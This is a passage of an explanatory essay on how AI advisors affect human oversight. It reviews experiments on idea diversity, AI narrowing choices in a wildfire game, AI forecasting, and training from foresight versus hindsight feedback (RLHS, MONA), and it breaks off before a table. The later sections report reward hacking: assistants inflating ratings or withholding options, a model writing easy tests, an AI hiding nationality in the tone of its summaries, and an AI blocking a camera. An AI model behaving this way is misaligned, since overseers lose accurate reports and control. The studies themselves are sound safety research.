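| Average result | No time limit, no chatbot | No time limit, chatbot | Time limit, no chatbot | Time limit, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
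| Breadth | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
| Depth | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Recall of own points | 1.90 | 1.68 | 1.99 | 1.44 |
| Sense of ownership | 5.59 | 4.96 | 5.16 | 4.45 |
| Picked the successful startup | 62.1% | 65.9% | 54.3% | 64.8% |

Without a chatbot, people covered only about two categories per startup. Most of their points were about customers and the market, and 13–17% were about topics such as costs, competitors or funding. With the chatbot, that share rose to 30–42%. If unaided judgement is this narrow, an advisor could widen it considerably.

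However, the experiment's design strongly influenced this result. The researchers gave the chatbot the ten categories and instructed it to list ten pros and ten cons, labelled by category, whenever a participant asked for pros and cons. They then scored participants' lists on the same ten categories. A participant could get the material for a perfect breadth score of 20 by asking one question about each startup, and at least one participant got that score. The experiment shows that a chatbot can move people towards categories its designers have already listed, but not how it affects people's attention to categories the designers missed.

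Kanis and colleagues came across something like an eleventh category while choosing startups for the experiment. They dropped one pair because the successful company turned out to have copied a patented product. A founder is unlikely to mention that in a pitch, and the researchers had told their chatbot to rely on the information in the pitch. An investor would have had to look elsewhere to discover the problem, as the reservoir official would to learn about the embankment.

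Most of the gain in breadth disappeared under time pressure. Without a time limit, the chatbot raised the number of points people wrote from about 10 to 15, roughly estimated by multiplying breadth by depth. With a limit, the number seems to have fallen from about 8 to 6, though the points covered slightly more categories. People who used the chatbot with a time limit also reported more time pressure than any other group. The effect of time pressure matters for places like Ningbo, where dispatchers receive new figures every five minutes.

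It is also unclear how much of a longer list people had in mind. Chatbot users recalled fewer of the points they had written themselves, and fewer still of those the chatbot had supplied. They also felt less ownership of their lists and more overloaded with information. A point that someone pastes into a document and soon forgets hardly belongs in their outcome range, so the longer lists probably overstate how much the chatbot widened people's thinking.

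The broader lists did not lead to significantly better predictions, but this is weaker evidence against a benefit than it may seem. Under time pressure, 64.8% of chatbot users picked the successful startup, compared with 54.3% of the others. With groups of this size, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 25. When Kanis and colleagues repeated the test with a milk frother and an electric wagon, hurried chatbot users did significantly better. However, the researchers had excluded 37% of the hurried chatbot group from the main analysis, compared with less than 8% of the other groups, and including everyone lowered that group's success rate to 61%. Each test also used a single pair of startups, so participants made only one prediction. In the first test, they could have chosen correctly simply because they liked water bottles.

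Access to an AI advisor may also make overseers less likely to notice when they don't know enough. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), merely having the option to consult an AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer. Paying them for accuracy improved their answers but did not restore that willingness. The experiments did not study foreseeing consequences, but officials often call an engineer or talk to the villagers because they realize they don't know something, and an advisor that always offers an answer could remove that reason to ask.

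### Wider for each person, narrower for the group

Suppose five officials review a plan. Working alone, each thinks of four possible consequences, with no overlap, so together they cover twenty. They then start using the same AI advisor, and each lists the same eight. Each official now considers twice as many consequences, but the group's total has fallen from twenty to eight. An experiment that tested the officials individually would show an improvement, even though the institution was now more likely to miss something.

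Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they compared people with a language model. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and collected ten from each of 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They classified every idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it served and the form of the product, giving 810 possible combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 of these combinations and the model's covered 89.

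The ideas from a single session with the model were no narrower in range than those from a single person. In both cases, each further idea added about one new category. But first ideas varied less from session to session than from person to person. In random groups of ten, people's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories, and the model's covered 8.7.

Deng and colleagues attribute this to how knowledge is distributed. Each person knows a small and peculiar part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows the migration season, which would never occur to most people. Training merges the writing of millions of people into one model, and every new session draws on the same mixture. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), adds that models learn to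 favour common continuations of a text over rare ones. It also notes that what comes to mind depends partly on cues from one's surroundings, and that a popular model gives similar cues to millions of users. However, much of the review's evidence concerns writing style and opinions, and that evidence bears only indirectly on which dangers people think of.

The pattern holds beyond fitness products. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 student ideas for products costing under $50 with 200 ideas from GPT-4. They scored the similarity of two ideas by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The average similarity was 0.22 among the students' ideas and 0.41 to 0.43 among the model's. They found a gap in the same direction in all five datasets they examined, although in one it was tiny (0.17 against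 0.19).

Deng and colleagues warn that this kind of measure exaggerates the difference, because a language model phrases everything in a similar way. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope got a similarity score of 0.71, while two people's nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit got 0.37. Terwiesch and colleagues had anticipated this problem and used an AI to rewrite all the ideas, including the human ones, in the same style. Between 80% and 90% of the gap remained, so wording explains some of it but not most.

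GPT-4 still produced 35 of the 40 ideas that most attracted potential customers. The further a student's idea was from anything the model had suggested, the less people wanted to buy the product. A company can accept less variety because it needs only one excellent idea and can discard the rest. But a list of twenty sensible consequences may be of little use to an overseer if it omits the collapse of the embankment.

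### Prompts that bring the variety back

The lack of variety depends a lot on how people use the models. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways to increase variety, and measured the diversity of each resulting set of 100 ideas as one minus the average similarity between its ideas.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
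| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting short ideas, then making them more distinct | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making each idea "bolder", twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per fresh session | 0.452 |

Asking for bolder ideas gave one of the two worst results, because the model kept making ideas bold in the same way, and many of the products ended up with a scent. Starting a new session for every idea was even worse. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that sessions resemble each other most at the start, since every idea was the first in its session. Separate officials who each open a new chat and ask the same obvious question are in a worryingly similar position.

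Personas give each session a different starting point. Deng and colleagues drew theirs at random from a large public collection that included a retired politician and an ink chemist. With these ordinary personas, the model covered 208 combinations, the same number as the people did. With personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs, it covered only 164. However, each session explored less widely when the model used the ordinary personas. To counter this, Deng and colleagues had the model draft ten short titles, revise them to be more distinct, and then write them up. With both methods together, the model covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for an equal number of people. People who followed the same drafting procedure did no better than people who didn't.

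A language model can therefore produce a wider range of ideas than a crowd, but only if someone prompts it in the right way. Newer models may still need such prompting. Terwiesch and colleagues found that nearly all the later models they tested produced more diverse ideas than the original GPT-4, though the newest of these models dated from early 2025. When Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol, its first ideas covered only 4.2 categories per group of ten, about half as many as GPT-4o's.

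Producing more ideas also helps, up to a point. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea was from the nearest AI idea. As the pool of AI ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the most isolated student idea, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Nothing suggests that this idea was a good one, but a danger known to a few local people might be isolated in the same way, and the model would then have to produce many more ideas to come close to it.

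The comparisons so far set the model's ideas against people's ideas, but an overseer works with the model. *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested several ways of working together by asking 486 people to think of new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. Some people wrote a short idea that GPT-4.1 then rewrote, some received suggestions from it, and others received analogies and questions. Rewriting moved people's ideas closer to the average of the group's original ideas, and suggestions did the same to a lesser extent. Analogies and questions moved ideas further from that average. One participant had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that the cameras could see in the dark, the idea became a system for detecting threats.

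Distance from the original average is an imperfect measure, since all the ideas could move away from it in the same direction. But the finished ideas also differed more from each other when the model asked questions than when it rewrote people's ideas. People reported a higher mental workload when the model questioned them. When it rewrote their idea, they accepted the new version without developing it further in 90% of a sample of 20 conversations. Rewriting also produced the largest improvement in quality over working alone, so a manager who looked only at quality would choose it even though it made ideas more alike. A second experiment, with 640 people and a product-design task, supported the main findings.

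### Why did chatbot users seem to agree less?

Kanis and colleagues reported a result that appears to contradict the idea that AI makes people think alike. They measured "consensus", meaning how close each person's list was to the average list, and found significantly less of it among chatbot users, with or without a time limit.

Part of the explanation is that the average included everyone in the experiment. Suppose 60 people without a chatbot mention only value to the customer, and 40 people with one all mention the same ten categories, including that one. The average list then scores 1 for value to the customer and 0.4 for each of the other nine categories. Each list written without a chatbot differs from the average by 9 × 0.4 = 3.6, and each list written with one differs by 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The chatbot users therefore appear to agree less with the whole group, even though their lists are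 identical.

The real lists were not identical, because people asked the chatbot different questions and chose different points from its answers. But breadth and consensus had a strong negative correlation across the experiment (−0.80), as one would expect if long lists counted as unusual mainly because most lists were short. The consensus score doesn't compare chatbot users with each other, which would settle the question. It also doesn't capture differences within a category. Two investors who copied the same sentence about shipping costs would be counted the same way as two who noticed different problems with costs.

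The tasks may also differ in how much people's ideas vary without help. Everyone in Kanis and colleagues' experiment watched the same videos, and without help most of them noticed the same thing, the product's appeal to customers. Their answers varied so little that a chatbot could add variety. People inventing fitness products draw on their own lives, so their ideas vary from the start, and a shared model can make them more alike. An advisor should then be most likely to narrow a group's range of ideas when its members know different things. The reservoir is such a case, since the engineers understand the river and the villagers understand the embankment.

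### From product ideas to risks

A list of product ideas is only a rough stand-in for a list of consequences. Lists of risks may be even more repetitive than lists of product ideas, because so many risks apply everywhere. A chatbot asked to list what could go wrong with a hospital's new AI system can easily fill a page with privacy, bias and overreliance. These risks are real, but they apply equally to a bank's system, so the hospital learns little about its own.

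People also tend to think in general terms when they have nothing specific to consider. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants most often mentioned risks to society and culture, especially before they had read any concrete scenarios. What they listed afterwards depended mainly on how someone in the scenario was using the AI. Telling them about a particular failure, such as a chatbot insisting that no African country's name begins with K, made little difference. A comparison between advised and unaided people therefore depends on how the researchers describe the situation, since some of the outcomes people list come from that description.

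*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to counting the outcomes people consider. Teams listed the risks of AI systems with or without support from a network of AI agents. Supported teams found an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the others. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole gain came from indirect ones, which are harder to foresee. Supported teams listed an average of 3.5 failures or limitations of the AI system itself, while the others listed none. They also listed more than twice as many social, economic and environmental harms.

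This is direct evidence that AI advice doesn't always narrow what people consider. However, this tool was designed to widen the list, unlike an advisor built to forecast floods or rank military plans. Teams that used the tool also named fewer privacy and security risks, 1.0 on average against 1.5, which is a small sign that some risks displaced others. The difference is small enough that it could easily be chance, but a drop like this wouldn't be visible in the total, which rose.

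### The cases nobody has tested

None of these experiments tested an AI advisor with people who oversee the same kind of decision in their real work. Kanis and colleagues' participants had business experience, but they were judging unfamiliar startups in an online study that paid £3.50. An engineer who has run a reservoir for twenty years might remember the embankment whatever the AI showed her, though she might also have learned to trust an AI that has been right for years. Deng and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts get stuck on familiar ideas more than novices do, so experience could increase or reduce the number of outcomes an overseer considers.

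The advisors also differed from models of consequences, such as flood simulations. Most were chatbots, which an official can ask what else could go wrong, whereas a model of consequences outputs only the quantities its designers chose. Its precise figures may also hold attention more firmly than a list of pros and cons. Such models could therefore narrow the range of outcomes people consider more than chatbots do, but no experiment here compared the two.

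The largest gap in the evidence concerns rare outcomes that the tool omits. To test directly whether people overlook these outcomes, researchers would have to deliberately omit a known danger from the advisor's output, then count how many people mention it with and without the tool. Kanis and colleagues instead used a chatbot that covered every category on which they scored people. The test would also require many experts. If 10% of unaided experts would mention the danger and the advisor cut that to 5%, researchers would need roughly 435 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few countries have that many reservoir managers.

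## When is it better to let an AI narrow the choices?

An overseer has limited attention, so she has to narrow the choices somehow. Suppose a plan has 40 possible consequences, four of them serious, and an official has time to examine eight. If she picks eight at random, she will find 0.8 of the serious ones on average. If an advisor picks eight that include three of the serious ones, she will do far better, even though the advisor leaves out the fourth, which she would have had a one-in-five chance of finding herself. Giving her all 40 would not help much, since people in Kanis and colleagues' experiment felt overloaded by far shorter lists.

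This argument depends on the advisor choosing better than the official would. Some recent experiments suggest that it often can.

### Fighting a wildfire with fewer choices

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026) tests a strict form of narrowing, in which an AI decides which actions a person may take. In the study, 1,600 people played a total of 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire. The forest is a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, while the other burning tiles may set fire to their neighbours. A burning tile left alone goes out after three steps. The player's score is the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

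The researchers trained a neural network on the game to estimate the value of each move. Their system rescales these estimates to run from 0 to 1, then offers the player every move within a margin, ε, of the best one. Suppose four burning tiles have values of 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0. With ε at 0.1, the player can choose between the first two, and with ε at 0.5, among the first three. With ε at 1, she can put out any tile. With ε at 0, she can put out only the first, so the AI in effect decides. Tiles outside the margin appear faded, and she can't select them.

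The best margin depends on how good the players are as well as the AI, so the researchers find it by trial. They use a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among options with unknown payoffs:

1. The algorithm splits the range of ε into two halves and tests the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75, in a few games.
2. It drops any interval whose average result falls too far below the best.
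3. It halves the intervals that remain and tests their midpoints in more games. In the researchers' version, the number of games per midpoint goes from 4 to 16 to 64 and so on.

Judging a whole interval of margins by its midpoint works only if similar margins give similar results. To ensure this, the system adds a small random boost to the value of every move except the best. As the margin ε grows, the chance of admitting a new move in a given situation then rises gradually instead of jumping from never to always. Straitouri and colleagues prove that, with the boost, the average result changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in ε.

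The researchers gave players margins from across the whole range and ran the algorithm on the recorded results. The best margin was about 0.1. With it, people did 29.65% better than people who could put out any tile, and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The measure is roughly the number of tiles lost, so if people on their own lost 50 tiles, people using the system would lose about 35 and the AI about 36.

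Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI. The extra 2% is still interesting because the players did not have to work out when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, which people often find hard. But the margin is small, and the researchers seem to have picked the best value of ε and measured its advantage on the same games, which tends to exaggerate a difference. They also describe the game as a toy. In their theory, people can add the most when they know something the AI can't observe, such as what a patient told a doctor, but in the game the player and the AI saw the same grid.

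### Forecasting real events

Next year's business ventures are a harder test of whether an AI's foresight is good enough to direct a person's attention, because nobody can practise on them, whereas the wildfire AI could practise on as many simulated fires as its designers wanted. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) took 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter and asked people and language models to predict which would raise the most. They collected all the forecasts within 72 hours and put them in a public archive before anyone knew the results, so no model could have learned the answers in training.

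Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons (30 × 29). A group of 346 managers split the same 870 comparisons among themselves. Three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using technology. All of them used the same anonymous summaries, each about 500 words long.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
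|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by each forecaster's five highest-ranked projects with the money raised by the five that actually did best.

With only 30 projects, chance could explain the gap between the best model and the best investor (p = 0.063), but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the model and the managers (p = 0.001). Averaging the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67, worse than using the model alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a human who has the final say over a better forecaster mostly adds errors. Their warning goes further than the case for narrowing, since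 it suggests leaving the human out of the evaluation altogether.

The managers ranked pairs of projects little better than chance, yet their top five picks captured 85% of the available money, far more than the best investor's. The five most successful projects raised nearly 90% of all the money, so recognising those few mattered far more than ranking the rest. A forecaster can therefore be poor on average but good at spotting the outcomes with the largest stakes, or the reverse. However, this is one small sample, and one or two lucky picks would have been enough to produce the managers' figure.

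On more general questions, AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

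Tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid that problem, because ten professional forecasters answer new questions each season and the AI systems can't see their answers. On a scale where zero means a tie, a team of the ten best AI systems scored −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score as −0.26, a difference that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

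Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as a forecast, are a tougher standard. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the squared error of a live market, even after allowing for the market's constant updating. According to Dominus (2026), none of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 had demonstrably beaten the market prices they received with their questions. Those forecasters include the superforecasters, so the result does not show that people forecast better than AI. But a market can combine knowledge that no single forecaster has.

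Overseers also tend to ask what will happen if they take a particular action. A tournament might ask whether a town will flood this month, but the reservoir official needs to know whether it will flood if she releases water today. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

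Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead the official. If dispatchers release water early mainly before the worst storms, floods will be more common after early releases, even though the releases make them smaller. She needs to know what her own choice would cause. The institute is studying this with a computer strategy game because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a real reservoir.

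### When the goal is disputed or the world changes

Everyone in the wildfire game wanted to save as many tiles as possible. The bandit algorithm needs a single number to maximise, such as the number of tiles saved, but real overseers often disagree about what that number should be.

Suppose the reservoir official has four release schedules, with these costs in millions of dollars:

| Schedule | Flood damage | Water shortage | Total |
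|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Moderate | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Late | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Badly timed | 9 | 9 | 18 |

An advisor that minimises the total and uses a tight margin would offer only the moderate schedule. But villagers might count flood damage double, which would make the early schedule best, and farmers might count the shortage double, which would make the late one best. By leaving out both, the advisor would settle the political question of how to weigh these harms before the official saw it.

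This objection doesn't apply to all narrowing. The advisor could drop only schedules that are worse than another on both counts. That would remove the badly timed one and leave three for the official to weigh. This helps the official less than a single recommendation would, but neither side of the dispute loses an option it might have wanted.

A change in the environment is harder to deal with. The wildfire AI learned under the same fire rules as the test. If the wind began carrying sparks across two tiles at a time, the AI's values would be wrong, and a margin of 0.1 could prevent players from putting out the tile that now mattered most. The designers could search for a new margin, but that could take many games. One of their demonstrations of the algorithm allowed for 30,000. A reservoir with ten serious storms a year would take 3,000 years to produce that many storms. Its engineers would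 have to use simulated storms, and the simulation would share the gaps in the advisor's model.

People don't necessarily cope better than AI with change. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Company leaders have commercial reasons for optimism, so they may have been partly lucky. Still, people who knew the field did better than the forecasters with the best general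 records. An institution facing a change might therefore do better to ask its own engineers than the human or AI forecaster with the highest average score.

### Choosing well and noticing what is missing

Overseers have to choose well among the outcomes the advisor models and also detect outcomes it doesn't model. These two jobs are easy to confuse, and almost all the evidence for narrowing the choices is about the first.

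Two players of the wildfire game could be equally good at picking tiles, but only one of them would notice a fuel depot just beyond the edge of the map. The game has no fuel depots, so the two would get the same score however many rounds they played. Even if narrowing the choices works well in the game, the scores can't show whether it makes people less likely to notice such a danger.

The forecasting contests have the same limitation. Csaszar and colleagues' anonymous summaries made the comparison fair, but they also kept forecasters from looking elsewhere for a problem like the copied patent that Kanis and colleagues came across. In a forecasting tournament, whoever writes the question has already thought of the event. An AI that can estimate the probability of an embankment breach very well doesn't help an official who doesn't think to ask about one, much as a bank's VaR doesn't help a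 director who never asks about the losses beyond it.

The two jobs can also require opposite designs. A wildfire player who learned that people were trapped beside a faded tile would not be able to put out that tile. The designers could let players override the system, but players would then have to judge when to trust the AI, which the system was meant to spare them. That judgement is a nuisance when the model includes every danger, but it is the only protection left against a danger the model omits.

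A simple calculation shows how much each job matters. Let G be the average gain from better choices, p the chance of an unmodelled disaster and L its cost. Let q₀ be the official's chance of noticing the danger in time without the advisor, and q₁ her chance with it. If noticing the danger is enough to prevent it, narrowing is worthwhile when

G > (q₀ − q₁) × p × L.

Suppose ordinary flood damage and water shortages cost $10 million per storm, and narrowing reduces this by 30%, as in the wildfire game, so G is $3 million. As before, the embankment has a 3% chance of a $200 million breach, so p × L is $6 million. Narrowing is then worthwhile unless it lowers the official's chance of noticing the embankment by more than 50 percentage points, which would be a very large drop. If a breach would cost $2 billion, a drop of more than five points would make narrowing a mistake.

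The case for letting an AI narrow the choices is strong when people make a decision often, the stakes are modest, and they agree on the goal, as in a first screening of startups. A missed problem does little harm, and the gains from better choices add up. The case is much weaker when missing a single problem could be catastrophic, because the answer then depends on a small change in the overseer's chance of noticing it. Straitouri and colleagues measured the gain from better choices in their game, but neither they nor the forecasting studies measured that change.

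Letting an AI narrow the choices could be a change for the better. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that people may contribute most before an AI evaluates the options, by framing the question and gathering information. An official whose advisor compares the schedules in seconds has time to call the village and ask about the embankment. None of these studies tested whether people use the time that way.

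## What happens when AI is trained on its overseers' expectations?

Developers also use people's judgements of AI output to train the AI, so a failure to foresee a consequence can affect how a system behaves long afterwards. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people repeatedly choose the better of two answers from a language model. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to give answers scores that predict these choices. In the standard formula, an answer has a 50% chance of beating another with the same score, and about a 73% chance if its score is one point higher. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher.

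People usually make these choices before anyone has acted on the answers, so they are giving foresight feedback, a rating of an AI's action from someone who hasn't seen its consequences. Hindsight feedback comes from someone who has seen them, such as a traveller who rates a chatbot's hotel recommendation after the stay rather than straight after the chat.

### Ratings that the assistant can influence

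Foresight feedback includes a forecast of how things will turn out. A shopper who rates a recommendation highly must expect the purchase to turn out well, and much of what she expects comes from the assistant she is rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the assistant can therefore earn a higher rating either by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic.

One remedy is to show evaluators the simulated consequences of an assistant's advice before they rate it. For example, after an assistant advises a customer and the customer decides what to buy, a world model (a program that predicts consequences) simulates the result. The evaluator then rates the assistant knowing whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. Developers can keep the conversation out of the world model's input so that the assistant's claims don't influence the simulation.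 The counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers nobody reads, which removes a similar incentive to influence people through its answers.

Liang and colleagues tested this in an imaginary online shop. Each customer needed one feature and chose among three versions of a product. The assistant could see which features each version had, but the customer could not. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an item without the needed feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable item cost $1,000 scored 0.8. A large language model played the customers and evaluators and served as the world model.

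One assistant trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score fell to −0.71. When trained with simulated hindsight instead, the same assistant had a lower satisfaction rating (0.41), but its customers' average score was higher (0.18).

The researchers then had 200 people shop with a different pair of assistants. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then keep or return the item.

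| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Anyone who saw only the first row would have thought the two assistants were equally good. The study used only ten scenarios, and the assistants had generated their responses in advance. The consequences were also unusually easy to simulate, since they depended on whether a product had a listed feature.

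### When the AI supplies the hindsight

Simulated hindsight replaces a person's forecast with an AI's, which seems circular. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the world model may well be wrong, but argue that its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting what it says. They also tried simulating the results with the assistant's own, smaller model. Its simulations were less accurate, but customers still scored 0.12 on average, compared to 0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

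This is a good answer to the worry about manipulation, but it doesn't help with omissions. Suppose the reservoir official compares two release schedules by their simulated results. Keeping the river high causes $4 million of ordinary damage, and releasing water early causes $6 million. The simulation leaves out the embankment, so she prefers the high river every time, and training pushes the AI towards it. The 3% chance of a $200 million breach adds $6 million to the expected cost of keeping the river high, bringing it to $10 million and making it the worse choice. Without the simulation, she might have rated that schedule lower if she had heard that the embankment was soft, but a detailed picture of a dry village could reassure her.

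Adding the embankment to the simulation might not be enough. Suppose she makes 100 comparisons, each between one simulated result from each schedule. The embankment holds in 97 of them, and she prefers the high river every time it does. A reward model fitted to her choices scores that schedule ln(97/3), or about 3.5 points, higher. Her choices record which result she preferred but not by how much, so the three embankment failures count the same as three minor disappointments would. Showing her a summary of many simulated results for each schedule would avoid this.

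One of Liang and colleagues' examples shows how incomplete hindsight can teach an assistant to leave things out. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A, at $950, and Option B, at $770, both had them. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only Option A qualified, so the customer bought it. The evaluator learned how the purchase turned out but nothing about the other dishwashers, so it had no reason to lower the assistant's rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also tested a version that reveals all the information, which is possible in a shop with three products but much harder for a reservoir.

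Ratings provably approach the ideal as the simulation looks further ahead. For example, if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before and rewards lie between 0 and 1, stopping after 10 steps can distort the comparison between two assistants by up to 3.1, while stopping after 50 distorts it by less than 0.05. This bound accounts for harms that occur after the simulation ends, but not for harms the simulation could never produce.

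Real outcomes reflect things that a simulator leaves out. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training AI forecasters on how events turned out, so the feedback contains information nobody had when the AI made its prediction. If an AI was trained on a simulator that left out an embankment, a real breach of that embankment could then correct it. But developers would have to wait for the breach, and somebody would have to have asked about it.

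### Approving each step in advance

Some researchers prefer to leave outcomes out of the feedback. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. An AI acting over several steps can use an early action to make later evaluations less reliable. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains the AI to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards.

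Their method's full name is "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The AI maximises only

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step,

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. The AI can still follow a long plan, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task, then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the first model's tests it passed. One task was to decide whether a triangle is isosceles. A model could cheat by testing only isosceles triangles, then writing a program that answers "true" every time.

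Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to cheat by writing easy tests. Its programs earned high scores but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the scores were lower but the programs were better. Both methods scored the work in the same way, but under MONA, a high score for the program did not reward the model for having written easy tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

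MONA makes the overseer's foresight more important because the AI's long-term guidance comes from it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approvals correctly reflect how well an expert would do after each action, the AI will do at least as well as the expert. But if the official approves a schedule because she doesn't know about the embankment, a later breach won't lower the AI's reward. She has to hear about the breach and change her approvals. The AI is also unlikely to learn a good strategy if she can't see its point. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. In January 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and intended it for much more capable ones.

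MONA doesn't stop an AI from making the overseer too optimistic about a single step, the problem Liang and colleagues try to solve. Farquhar and colleagues accept this but argue that hindsight feedback is the riskier remedy. Their evidence comes from a task in which an AI summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on the loans from its summaries. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the AI to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and MONA prevented this. But when the researchers approved each summary according to how well a fixed copy of the decision-maker did with it, the AI again hid nationality in the tone.

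The two results are compatible. In the shop, customers know what they want and can recognise whether they got it, so seeing the result improves their ratings. In the loan task, the outcome score rewards the discrimination the designers wanted to prevent, so using outcomes makes training worse. The reservoir official would recognise a flooded village as a bad result, but if neither the simulation nor her own experience includes one, she will approve the schedule under either method.

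### What if the foresight comes from an AI?

An overseer who can't judge an action herself could ask a stronger forecaster. Farquhar and colleagues consider this less safe than relying on her own prediction but safer than using simulated outcomes. They point out that in the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was expected to score well. An AI forecaster could mislead her in the same way. It could also miss a danger, and she would then miss it too whenever she relied on its forecasts. Under MONA, outcomes would not directly correct the AI's behavior.

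In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced a perfect approver with a learned one. The AI plays a small game in which it should push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by blocking a camera. Ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time, and MONA with a perfect approver never did. With the best learned approver, the AI didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared to 99.9% of the time with the perfect approver. Heath used a very short training run, so the AI may not have learned the game. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a well-trained approver had a blind spot.

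In a less drastic arrangement, a person makes the judgement with help from an AI. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions that resemble oversight work, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Some people had no help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, or a series of subtasks that a Gemini model had often already filled in. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three people.

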